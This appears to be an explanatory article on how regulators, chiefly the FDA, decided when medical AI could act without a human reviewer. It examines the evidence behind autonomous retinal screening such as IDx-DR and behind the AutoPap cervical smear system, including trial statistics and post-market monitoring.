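# How regulators decided when an AI could act without a human checking its output

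## What it means to remove the human reviewer

A radiologist in the United States who reads a mammogram may use software that marks possible tumours on the image. The radiologist looks at the marks and the rest of the image, then writes the report. A family doctor's practice may use software that checks photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas for blood vessel damage caused by diabetes. The practice gives the patient the software's result without a clinician first interpreting the photographs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that controls the sale of medical devices, allowed both products.

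The radiologist is a human reviewer, meaning a person who must approve or can correct an individual output before it takes effect. The retinal software has autonomous authority, meaning legal permission for its output to take effect without a human reviewer. Regulators and legislators have given the same authority to credit scores, to cars with nobody at the wheel and, with conditions, to software that renews prescriptions in Utah. The kinds of evidence they had varied widely.

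Even the two medical products need different evidence. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the order that governs the marking software, describes it as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Its makers have to show that clinicians read images better with the software than without it. 24x7's *FDA Approves First Self-Sufficient AI-Powered Medical Device* reported that the retinal product, IDx-DR, was the first device to give a screening decision that no clinician also had to interpret. Because no clinician has to interpret the result, the evidence has to show how often the software itself is right. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) lists its two possible results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months. A wrong referral is discovered when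 the specialist examines the eye, but a wrong "negative" can go uncorrected for a year.

### How much of the output a person sees

Under prior review, a person checks every output before it takes effect. On paper this is the strongest form of control, but it depends on the reviewer actually checking. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that radiologists may stop verifying software that is right most of the time. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned. A radiologist who distrusts the software too much can also reject correct results.

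In a looser arrangement, an output goes ahead unless a person stops it. *CPT Appendix S*, an American Medical Association (AMA) classification that guides the wording of billing codes for medical services, includes this arrangement. At one of its levels, the software must give people a reasonable opportunity, for instance through an alert, to cancel an action before it happens. There is still a human reviewer, since somebody can correct the output in time, but nobody has to approve it.

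In later review, a person checks every output after it has taken effect. This cannot prevent an error, so its value depends on whether the error is still reversible when the reviewer gets to it. A week's delay may matter little for a mild skin cream, but if a car fails to brake, the review comes too late to help anyone the car hit.

Under sampled review, people check only a fraction of the outputs, which can estimate an error rate but is a poor way to catch individual errors. If a month's outputs contain seven errors and reviewers draw one output in ten at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. It would take 29 errors for the reviewers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The care pathway pilots in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* move through all three forms, from prior review to weekly later review to a monthly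 sample of at least 10%.

In the least supervised systems, nobody routinely checks individual outputs. Lenders do not reread each automated loan refusal, and no person could approve each steering movement of a self-driving car. People instead monitor the total numbers of complaints, defaults and crashes.

The FDA set out a similar scale in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four steps: software that only informs, software that directs an action, software that acts under a health professional's supervision, and software that acts with full autonomy. A separate scale covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Lenz reads the two scales as the usual engineering measures of risk, with the first representing the probability of harm and the second its severity.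 An unsupervised error is more likely to do harm because fewer people have a chance to intercept it. The grid formed by the two scales is not yet policy, and the agency's page for the paper describes it as for discussion only. The paper also does not settle how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, as the law firm Covington & Burling points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

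The word "autonomous" doesn't reliably show where a system sits on this range. In retinal screening, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026), it means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care and that the software identifies people who need a specialist without making the final diagnosis. The AMA uses the word more broadly. Its lowest autonomous level covers software whose recommendation a physician must accept or reject, which is prior review. At its highest level, the software starts treatment or further tests by itself, but physicians must still review its performance, typically over many interventions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a study of robots in clinical care, objects to single labels for this reason and proposes reporting separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system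 and who remains accountable.

Removing the human reviewer removes the check on each output, but people usually still choose which patients or roads the system may deal with, monitor its results over time, and take the cases it passes on. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes the physician's role as moving from real-time control to authorisation beforehand and supervision afterwards. Whether the remaining controls make up for the missing check is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from one system to the next.

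### Four legal routes to autonomous authority

A regulator can authorise a product, as the FDA does with medical devices. American law sorts these devices into three classes, with the heaviest requirements in Class III. A new kind of device starts in Class III unless the agency reclassifies it or finds it substantially equivalent to a device already in a lower class. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, places retinal diagnostic software, which works without a human reviewer, in Class II rather than Class III. Software that marks mammograms is also in Class II. For both, the agency relies on "special controls", requirements it writes for one type of device.

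Europe also regulates by product. A manufacturer needs a CE mark, and for most diagnostic software an independent certification body must assess the device first. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a September 2026 certificate lets the company Vara's software issue reports on normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist.

Product authorisation requires most of the evidence before sale. When a commenter asked the FDA to make collecting data after sale a condition for image-marking software, the agency declined, citing nearly 20 years of regulating such devices and a decade with no problems reported through its device reporting system. For generative AI, the agency is now asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the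 FDA has offered this exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

For driverless cars, California instead issues a permit to the operator. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows a named company to test or run its vehicles under stated conditions, and can suspend that permission. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, sets standards for the vehicles themselves, investigates defects and can order recalls.

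American lenders do not need a regulator's approval before letting a credit-scoring model refuse loans without human review. A general rule allows this from the day they install the model, as long as their decisions comply with the laws on discrimination and on notices to applicants. Credit regulators, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Reserve, write the detailed rules and examine lenders' conduct afterwards. European data protection law also sets a general rule, but it gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made without meaningful human involvement. National data protection authorities enforce this right but do not approve scoring models before use.

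The remaining route is a temporary waiver, often called a regulatory sandbox. The state suspends an existing rule for one company for a limited time, partly to find out whether the rule should change. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy arranges these waivers with the agency that regulates the relevant profession.

The regulatory route strongly affects when evidence appears and who holds it. A device maker has to produce a study before the first sale. A lender may hold years of data on its model's errors that no outsider sees until an examiner or a court asks for it. Under a waiver, much of the evidence emerges only once the system is already dealing with real people.

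### The vocabulary of the evidence

A household smoke alarm can illustrate most of the terms that regulators use. Its sensitivity is the share of real fires in which it sounds. Its specificity is the share of evenings without a fire on which it stays quiet, including those when someone burns toast. To calculate either number, someone has to check whether there really was a fire. That check is the reference standard, the best available independent answer, against which testers score the outputs. In medicine, the reference standard may be a biopsy or the judgement of a panel of experts, who can be wrong. Some tests instead use concordance, the share of cases in which the system and a human expert reach the same decision. High concordance is weaker evidence than high accuracy, since the system and the expert can make the same mistake.

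Without a human reviewer, sensitivity matters more than specificity because missed cases are less likely to be caught than false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people are screened, 100 of them have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 sick people and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of those it refers don't have the disease. Specialists will discover these false alarms when they examine the referred patients. But nobody examines the 820 people the test cleared, including the 10 who have the disease.

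Such figures hold only for the permitted conditions, meaning the patients, roads, products or tasks for which the AI may act without review. For vehicles, these conditions are called the "operational design domain". *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* borrows the idea, pairing its levels of autonomy with a "clinical operating domain".

The fallback is what happens when the system cannot or should not decide. A smoke alarm with a low battery chirps until someone comes. Medical software may refer the patient, and a driverless car may make a safe stop. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes partially automated systems that make the medical decision themselves but ask for human input in certain cases. Handing over an individual case like this is called escalation. It also affects how to read an accuracy figure, because software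 that answers only the easiest 70 cases in 100 can score very well on those while people still have to deal with the other 30.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A landlord might write one for the fire alarms in a block of flats, arguing that every tenant would wake in time and supporting that claim with the position of each alarm, the test records, the arrangements for changing batteries and an account of what happens if one alarm fails. Setting out the argument this way makes it easier for a critic to find the weak step.

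### What a run without failures proves

Developers often report that a system made no serious errors in testing. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and is easy to calculate.

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails in any one case, and suppose that the cases are independent. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty:

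(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if there is no failure in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read of operations with a complication rate of zero. For smaller n, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. With 10 trials it is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact form and shows how little a small trial can exclude. In its example, seven patients receive a treatment meant to prevent hearing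 loss from a cancer drug, and none loses any hearing. At 90% confidence, this rules out a true hearing-loss rate of 31%, the rate the paper cites for the cancer drug alone, but not a rate of 25%.

If testers check 300 outputs from an automated system and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. If the system then handles 100,000 cases a year, that result is compatible with as many as 1,000 errors a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 cases without an error. A single error would raise the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases checked.

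The rule applies to subgroups separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, so if only 30 of the 300 cases came from patients over 80, the bound for those patients is 10%. Software errors also tend to share a cause. A program that misreads one image from a particular model of camera may misread all of them, and 300 cases from a clinic without that camera would not reveal the problem. An update to the software can make the old trials irrelevant, so regulators need change control, meaning rules on which changes require new evidence or new permission. The rule also assumes that somebody looked for failures. The FDA's decade without problem reports on image-marking software is some reassurance, but it can't be treated as a run of n successes, because a report depends on a clinician noticing the error and sending it in.

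Three questions therefore apply to every case in which a regulator or legislator has let a system act alone. What evidence showed that the system was reliable, in how many trials and against what reference standard? What did people monitor once its outputs took effect unchecked, and could they have detected a failure? What happened to the patient, borrower or passenger when the system could not decide?

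## Clinical trials against a reference standard: screening for diabetic eye disease

The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after receiving the application. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised, although an older kind of machine had been clearing some cervical smears without human review since the late 1990s. The maker, an Iowa company then named IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the software as LumineticsCore.

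The argument for screening without a clinician starts with missed eye examinations. Diabetic retinopathy often causes no symptoms in its early stages, when treatment works best. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended examination schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). A test in the family doctor's office could reach people who never make a separate trip to a specialist.

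### From photograph to referral

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the central part of the retina. The photographs go over the internet to the company's servers, where an algorithm checks the focus, exposure and colour balance, and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If the images aren't good enough, the operator can make three attempts, then widen the pupils with eye drops and make three more. In the trial, about 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs and 24% needed the drops. Such immediate feedback also reduced the share of unreadable images in a national screening programme, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*.

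Once the images pass, separate detectors look for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, the same signs that eye doctors look for. Another algorithm combines their findings and recommends a referral if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or rescreening in 12 months if it doesn't. This threshold follows the American Academy of Ophthalmology's advice that people with no retinopathy or a mild form be checked yearly and everyone else more closely. A family doctor can therefore act on the result without knowing how to interpret retinal images.

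### The trial

Between January and July 2017, investigators at 10 primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training, so the trial tested the whole procedure as an ordinary clinic would carry it out, not just the algorithm. IDx paid for the study and had authors on the paper. To keep the company from influencing the result, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and held the images and outputs until the data were final.

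After the software gave its result, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each patient's retinas and a scan that measures retinal thickness. These went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for clinical trials. Three readers there, who did not know the software's results, decided the severity of the retinopathy by majority vote, and their decision was the reference standard.

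Of the 892 patients who completed the procedures, 852 had a completed grade from the reading centre, and 819 of those (96.1%) also had a usable result from the software. The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that the investigators had chosen in advance.

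The specificity needed the model's correction because the sample overrepresented people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting such people specifically, to get enough cases of retinopathy to measure sensitivity. These recruits accounted for 319 of the 819 patients and 101 of the 198 cases. Without them, the prevalence would have been 19.4% (97 of 500) instead of the reported 23.8% (though 198 of 819 is 24.2%). The paper's Methods describe no such correction for sensitivity, so if people with poor control also have more obvious disease, the reported sensitivity of 87.2% is somewhat too high.

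The trial gave strong evidence that the software's true sensitivity was above 75%, but did not establish that it was above 85%. According to the abstract, sensitivity exceeded a "superiority endpoint" of 85%. The best estimate was slightly above that figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. In the Methods, the hypothesis to be rejected was that sensitivity was below 75%, or, for specificity, below 77.5%. The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, which investigators use to calculate how many patients a trial needs. Establishing a true sensitivity above 85% would have required the software to find about 180 of the 198 cases.

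Missing data could have weakened even the 75% claim. Forty patients had no grade from the reading centre, so the investigators recalculated sensitivity as if every missing grade had contradicted the software. It fell to 80.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 76.7%, still above the 75% floor. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, also gives 80.7% but counts 35 such patients and describes the assumption differently.

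Most of the patients the software missed had less severe disease. The photographs showed vision-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the software referred 37 of them. It also referred all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which fragile new blood vessels grow. That is reassuring, but 16 successes out of 16 are still compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%, by the exact form of the calculation behind the rule of three. The software did less well on swelling at the centre of the macula, referring 16 of the 19 patients whose thickness scans showed it.

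### Two comparisons that need care

In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in the clinic, because novices took the photographs and the patients came from ordinary practices. The reference standard was also harder to match, because the reading centre examined images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images did. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same images as the software.

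A later trial of a handheld version shows that a sensitivity figure means little unless one knows what the reference readers were able to see. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) scored the same set of software outputs against two reference standards. Sensitivity per eye was 97.3% against experts who read the same handheld images as the software, but 79.6% against the full set of wide images and scans.

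The 2018 paper also compares the software with ophthalmologists. It cites studies from 1993, 2002 and 2004 in which eye doctors, looking into the eye with an instrument, had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% on the same severity scale. These figures can't show that the software is better than a specialist, because no ophthalmologist examined the patients in the 2017 trial, the older studies had different patients, and the paper gives no specificities. A doctor who examines the eye may also notice diseases that the software ignores. The studies do support the conclusion that the human check was far from perfect, and many people with diabetes weren't getting one at all.

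### What the error rates mean for a clinic

The ratio of missed cases to false positives depends on how common the disease is. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients with usable images, first at the prevalence the paper reports and then at 10%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 23.8% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Have more than mild retinopathy | 238 | 100 |
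| Correctly referred | 208 | 87 |
| Missed | 30 | 13 |
| Referred needlessly | 71 | 84 |
| Share of referrals who have the disease | 75% | 51% |
| Share of cleared patients who have the disease | 4.2% | 1.5% |

At the lower prevalence, the software misses fewer people, but about half of its referrals are unnecessary. Only the patients have changed, but a specialist who receives these referrals might think the software has got worse. The effect is even stronger where disease is rare. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of a different system at an outpatient clinic in Liberia, reports a specificity of 99.7%, yet more than a quarter of the positive results were wrong.

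Patients with unreadable images are sent to a specialist, as are those with positive results, because an unreadable image can itself be a sign of eye disease. Nearly half of the patients whom the 2017 trial could not analyse had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with a tenth of the others. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a competing product on images from 101,710 past clinic visits. The product could not read the images from 910 visits, and 342 of those visits (38%) were by patients with potentially treatable retinopathy, compared with about 5% of all visits.

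After a false negative, the patient is not referred to anyone who could catch the error before the next screening. The FDA gave three reasons in its decision summary for accepting this risk. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so next year's test gives another chance to find it. Patients should still see an eye care professional as usual for other conditions. The agency also considered the software accurate enough to make misses unlikely.

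The advice to see a specialist as usual is the weakest of the three, since the product is largely meant for people who don't. The argument from repeated testing also requires the second test to be reasonably independent of the first. In a separate experiment, three operators using two cameras took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 patients. For 23 of the patients, every readable set gave the same result. This consistency is desirable, but it suggests that the software could miss the same patient again the next year unless the disease has progressed enough for the software to detect it. Slow progression makes a missed year less harmful, but it may also make a second miss more likely.

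Without a clinician, there is no one to notice signs of other diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. It referred 13 of the 26 patients with possible signs of macular degeneration. The software could not recognise either disease, and presumably referred these patients because it detected retinopathy, rightly or wrongly.

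### The conditions the FDA attached

The decision created the Class II category of retinal diagnostic software, in which later products could also be classified. The agency published the classification in 2022 as *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device*. The special controls for the category require a maker to analyse how the software could fail and to test its accuracy under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals for every measure. The maker must also show how much results vary between users and between cameras. It has to provide a training programme and test whether it works, because badly taken photographs are one of the main causes of failure.

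IDx-DR may be used only for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and the labelling limits use to patients without visual symptoms. The labelling also warns clinics not to use the software to look for other eye diseases. If the software can't produce a result after the drops, the clinic should send the patient to an eye care provider.

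None of the special controls requires a maker to measure accuracy after the product goes on sale. General rules require manufacturers to report certain adverse events, but nobody has to have an expert recheck images from a sample of patients the software cleared. In ordinary use, specialists examine the patients the software refers, so a clinic can learn what share of the positive results were right, but it can't learn the sensitivity without knowing how many of the cleared patients had the disease.

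As part of the original authorisation, IDx had to give the FDA a protocol stating how large a software change must be before it needs a new clearance. The FDA gave one such clearance in June 2022, for a version with a new image-quality check. According to the agency's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company ran the new version on the stored photographs from the 2017 trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, both almost unchanged, while the share of patients with a usable result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%.

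Stored images make such a test quick and allow an exact comparison between versions. But they can't fully show how a new quality check will work in a clinic, because the operators in 2017 retook their photographs in response to the old one. If a company reuses the same images for every update, it may also choose changes that happen to suit those 800 or so patients.

In December 2022, Congress gave makers another way to handle updates, the predetermined change control plan. A maker can submit the plan with its product, describing the changes it expects to make later, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. The 2018 protocol specified when the company had to return to the FDA, whereas an accepted plan lets a maker release the changes it describes without a new application, even if they would otherwise have required one. Changes outside the plan may still need an application.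 The tests in the plan matter a great deal for software without a human reviewer, because no clinician at the practice is reading the images and might notice that an update has made the results worse.

### The products that followed

EyeArt, made by the Californian company Eyenuk, was the next to reach the American market. *Eyenuk gets FDA nod for AI-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool* (Bryant, 2020) reported its clearance in August 2020, and *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* summarises its trial. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS followed in 2022, and in April 2024 Healio's *FDA clears fully autonomous AI for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* reported the first clearance of such software for a handheld camera. In August 2026, a company-led team published the three trials behind the AEYE-DS clearances in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care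 screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). The handheld version of IDx-DR, LumineticsGo, did not yet have FDA authorisation when Abràmoff and colleagues reported its trial in December 2024.

| Product and camera | Patients recruited | Sensitivity | Specificity | Usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, tabletop | 900 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
| EyeArt | 942 | about 96% | about 88% | 97% |
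| AEYE-DS, tabletop | 531 | 93% | 91% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, first trial | 317 | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, second trial | 365 | 93% | 89% | 99% |
| LumineticsGo, handheld | 626 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 95.8% |

The table is weaker evidence than it appears for Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' conclusion that AEYE-DS is better than IDx-DR. Their percentages imply that the tabletop trial had only 57 patients with the disease, and AEYE-DS detected 53 of them. The confidence interval for its sensitivity, 83% to 97%, overlaps heavily with that for IDx-DR. All 317 patients in the first handheld trial had also taken part in the tabletop trial, so the "over 1,200 patients" in the paper's title were closer to 900 people. The practical gains are easier to accept. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye instead of two, and about nine in ten patients didn't need the drops.

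LumineticsGo raises the harder question of whether a regulator should accept a less accurate test because more people will get it. Its handheld camera is cheaper and easier to use but captures less of the retina. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with disease that threatened vision. None of the 14 had symptoms, and most had swelling of the macula. The reading centre's experts missed the same 14 and nine more when they had only the handheld camera's images, so having a person review those images would not have helped.

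Abràmoff and colleagues estimate the share of all diseased patients that a test finds by multiplying the share of people who get the test by the share with a usable result and by the sensitivity. For IDx-DR, the product of the last two is 0.961 × 0.872, or about 0.84. For the handheld version, it is 0.958 × 0.815, or about 0.78. The handheld test therefore finds more cases in total if it reaches at least 7% more people. The calculation is sound for clinics that would otherwise have no camera. But a clinic that replaces its tabletop camera with the handheld one and tests the same patients would find about 57 fewer cases for every 1,000 people with the disease.

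### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

A radiologist who signs a report can be held responsible for it. With IDx-DR, the family doctor has not read the images and probably couldn't, so Digital Diagnostics accepts liability itself. Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, all from the company, write in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023) that the service "assumes liability arising from system failure or misdiagnosis". Hanhart and colleagues describe this as an exceptional contractual arrangement.

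The promise removes an obvious reason for a clinic to refuse the software, and it gives the company a financial interest in accuracy that the special controls don't provide. Its value to patients is less certain. The authorised product is expected to miss about one case in eight, so a court might have to decide whether a miss within that rate counts as a product failure. It's also unclear whether the wording covers a clinic that tests someone outside the permitted conditions or forgets to send a referral. And nobody can claim until someone discovers that the result was wrong.

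### Evidence from use

Few such discoveries reach the regulator. In May 2026, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device showed a single adverse-event report, from 2025. Its problem codes were glaucoma and raised eye pressure, which would fit a patient whose glaucoma went unnoticed after a retinopathy test, but the entry doesn't give the circumstances. The page may also cover only recent years, since it omits the 2018 authorisation.

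One report is weak evidence about accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Goldstein and colleagues followed four American health centres that together reached 174 examinations a month with IDx-DR. At the trial's error rates, those centres alone would miss between two and five cases a month, depending on the prevalence. Misses at the expected rate may not be reportable as adverse events. A clinic would also rarely recognise one, because by the time a specialist finds the disease, it's hard to tell whether the software overlooked it or it developed later.

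Most of the larger accuracy studies ran the software on old images. In the EyeArt study of 101,710 visits, sensitivity was 91.3% and specificity 91.1%. The images came from 404 primary care clinics, which is a much better sample of everyday photography than a trial at ten sites. But they dated from 2014 and 2015, and human graders had already decided those patients' care. The graders had also looked at the same photographs as the software, which makes for an easier reference standard to match. Employees of Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt, co-wrote the paper.

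In that study, the software cleared 83 patients whom the graders considered potentially treatable. An expert re-examined those 83 and agreed with the graders about only 16, so the study reported 16 misses. That count calls for caution because the expert did not re-examine all the patients on whom the software and graders had agreed, and a review limited to apparent misses can only reduce their number. The study also included regrading of a random sample of 192 visits, which is a fairer check but too small to show much about rare severe cases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that researchers in England ran EyeArt on 30,405 screening episodes from the national programme and found a sensitivity of 95.7%.

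Use has been modest. Hanhart and colleagues cite the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics with IDx-DR. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work on a rival product, say that IDx-DR and EyeArt together accounted for less than 0.1% of American screenings several years after clearance. Both figures could be right if most clinics with the software seldom use it. At two of the four centres that Goldstein and colleagues studied, use stayed low until a senior clinician took charge of promoting the software. At one of the two, use then rose from 8 to 95 examinations a month.

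The software seems able to get more people tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which every participant offered the autonomous test completed screening. It is harder to establish what happens after a positive result. All four of the American health centres booked the eye appointment before the patient left the building, and at least one employed a coordinator to follow up. Three of the four had no eye specialists and had to refer patients elsewhere. Goldstein and colleagues do not report how many patients kept their appointments. The accuracy trials also do not follow patients long enough to show whether screening saved their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* finds the same gap in most research on AI screening for retinopathy.

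## Letting software clear the normal cases: smears, X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions

IDx-DR gives a positive or negative result to every patient with readable photographs. A more cautious design lets the software decide only the easiest negatives. It scores each case for the risk of disease, closes the lowest-scoring cases as normal and passes the rest to people, who read them much as before. Cases the software can't process also go to people.

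Software used this way never sends anyone for tests or treatment on its own, so the only direct harm is missed disease in the share it clears. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 cervical smears, 100 of them from women with serious disease, and lets the software clear a quarter. A quarter chosen at random would contain about 25 of the 100 cases. If the software's ranking puts only two in the cleared quarter, people still see the other 98. If they normally find 80 of the 100, they now have to find 80 of 98, or about 82%, for the laboratory to do as well as before. That may be achievable with 2,500 fewer slides to read.

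A high rate of correct clearances is weak evidence that the software can recognize normal cases. In the same example, 99% of the slides would be normal even in the random quarter. A better measure is the share of all diseased patients whose cases are cleared, which rises as the laboratory lets the software clear more.

### AutoPap, the first test of the idea

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A trained laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches it under a microscope for cells that could become cancer. NeoPath, a company in Redmond, Washington, built the AutoPap to scan the slides with a video microscope and rank them by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells.

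The FDA first approved the machine for a safer task, rechecking slides that a person had already called negative, so it could add a finding but not remove one. The agency approved this quality-control version in September 1995, according to its *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996). The CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* confirms that in December 1997 no automated reader was yet permitted to make the first reading.

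NeoPath had already asked for that permission. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported that a panel of outside advisers to the FDA recommended against it in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary review by cytologists. The company returned in August 1997 with new data on about 31,500 slides, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The larger number may include slides left out of the analysis.

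Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, put every slide through two procedures. In the first, which was existing practice, cytotechnologists read every slide and the laboratory rechecked a random 10%. In the second, the AutoPap ranked the slides, and the laboratory filed the lowest-ranked quarter or so as normal. Cytotechnologists read the rest, knowing how the machine had ranked them, and the laboratory rechecked roughly the 15% with the highest ranks. When the two procedures disagreed about a slide, a further review decided which was right.

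The AutoPap procedure found more abnormal slides at each grade compared and improved specificity. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reported a 33% increase in abnormal findings and two possible cancers that the technicians had missed.

The regulator was right to compare the software with the care women were actually getting. People miss some abnormal slides on the first reading, and rechecking a random 10% of slides covers only about a tenth of those misses. Rechecking the most suspicious slides should cover many more.

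But the result is hard to interpret because the study compared two packages, and the AutoPap package also had a larger and better-aimed recheck and a ranking to guide the readers. Those features could have produced the whole gain even if the automatic clearing missed a few cases. The net result supports approving the package, but it doesn't show that leaving a quarter of slides unread was harmless on its own. The further review also covered only slides on which the two procedures disagreed, so disease that both missed did not count against either.

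The panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, on 28 January 1998, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May. According to its *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the machine could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing "no further review" and had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they considered high-risk, such as those from women with earlier abnormal results, HIV or bleeding after the menopause.

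In the study, the second review applied to the highest-ranked slides, which a person had already read, so it caught what people had missed rather than the machine's errors. The approval statement lists no recheck of the slides that nobody had read.

### How laboratories used it

By 2006, two large American laboratories were archiving about a fifth of their smears without anyone looking at them. Titus (2006), in *How Pap test automation is playing out*, interviewed the people in charge, including David Wilbur, first author of the 1998 study. Wilbur saw a benefit in leaving the lowest-risk slides unread, because a person who reads them will sometimes raise a false alarm, which may lead to treatment. He also thought the remaining slides kept readers alert because they had a higher proportion of abnormal cells.

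By then, some laboratories had begun to depart from the permitted conditions. Many European laboratories let the machine clear as much as 50% of slides. Some American users thought it perverse to deny the more sensitive method to the women at highest risk, and at least one laboratory ran high-risk slides through the machine before reading them by hand. Another laboratory learned which slides were high-risk only after loading them and had to remove them, which cut the share of slides the machine cleared from 23 or 24% to about 18%.

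Titus also found that it would be hard to learn from laboratories' experience. Large commercial laboratories had millions of results, but Wilbur doubted that any would publish an error rate, because lawyers would ask about the other 2% if a laboratory announced it had got 98% right.

The FDA kept control over changes to the software. In 2011 the manufacturer needed the agency's approval to replace one version of the ranking software with another. The approval took eight weeks, according to the FDA's *P950009 S013* (2011).

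### The British trial

The best later evidence comes from *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a trial in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. It randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to both manual and automation-assisted reading. Women with an abnormal result from either reading went for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy where necessary; those with milder abnormalities had a virus test first. This allowed the trial to compare how much confirmed disease each reading found, whereas many earlier studies had relied on experts' opinions of the slides. The main outcome was precancerous change serious enough to treat, or worse.

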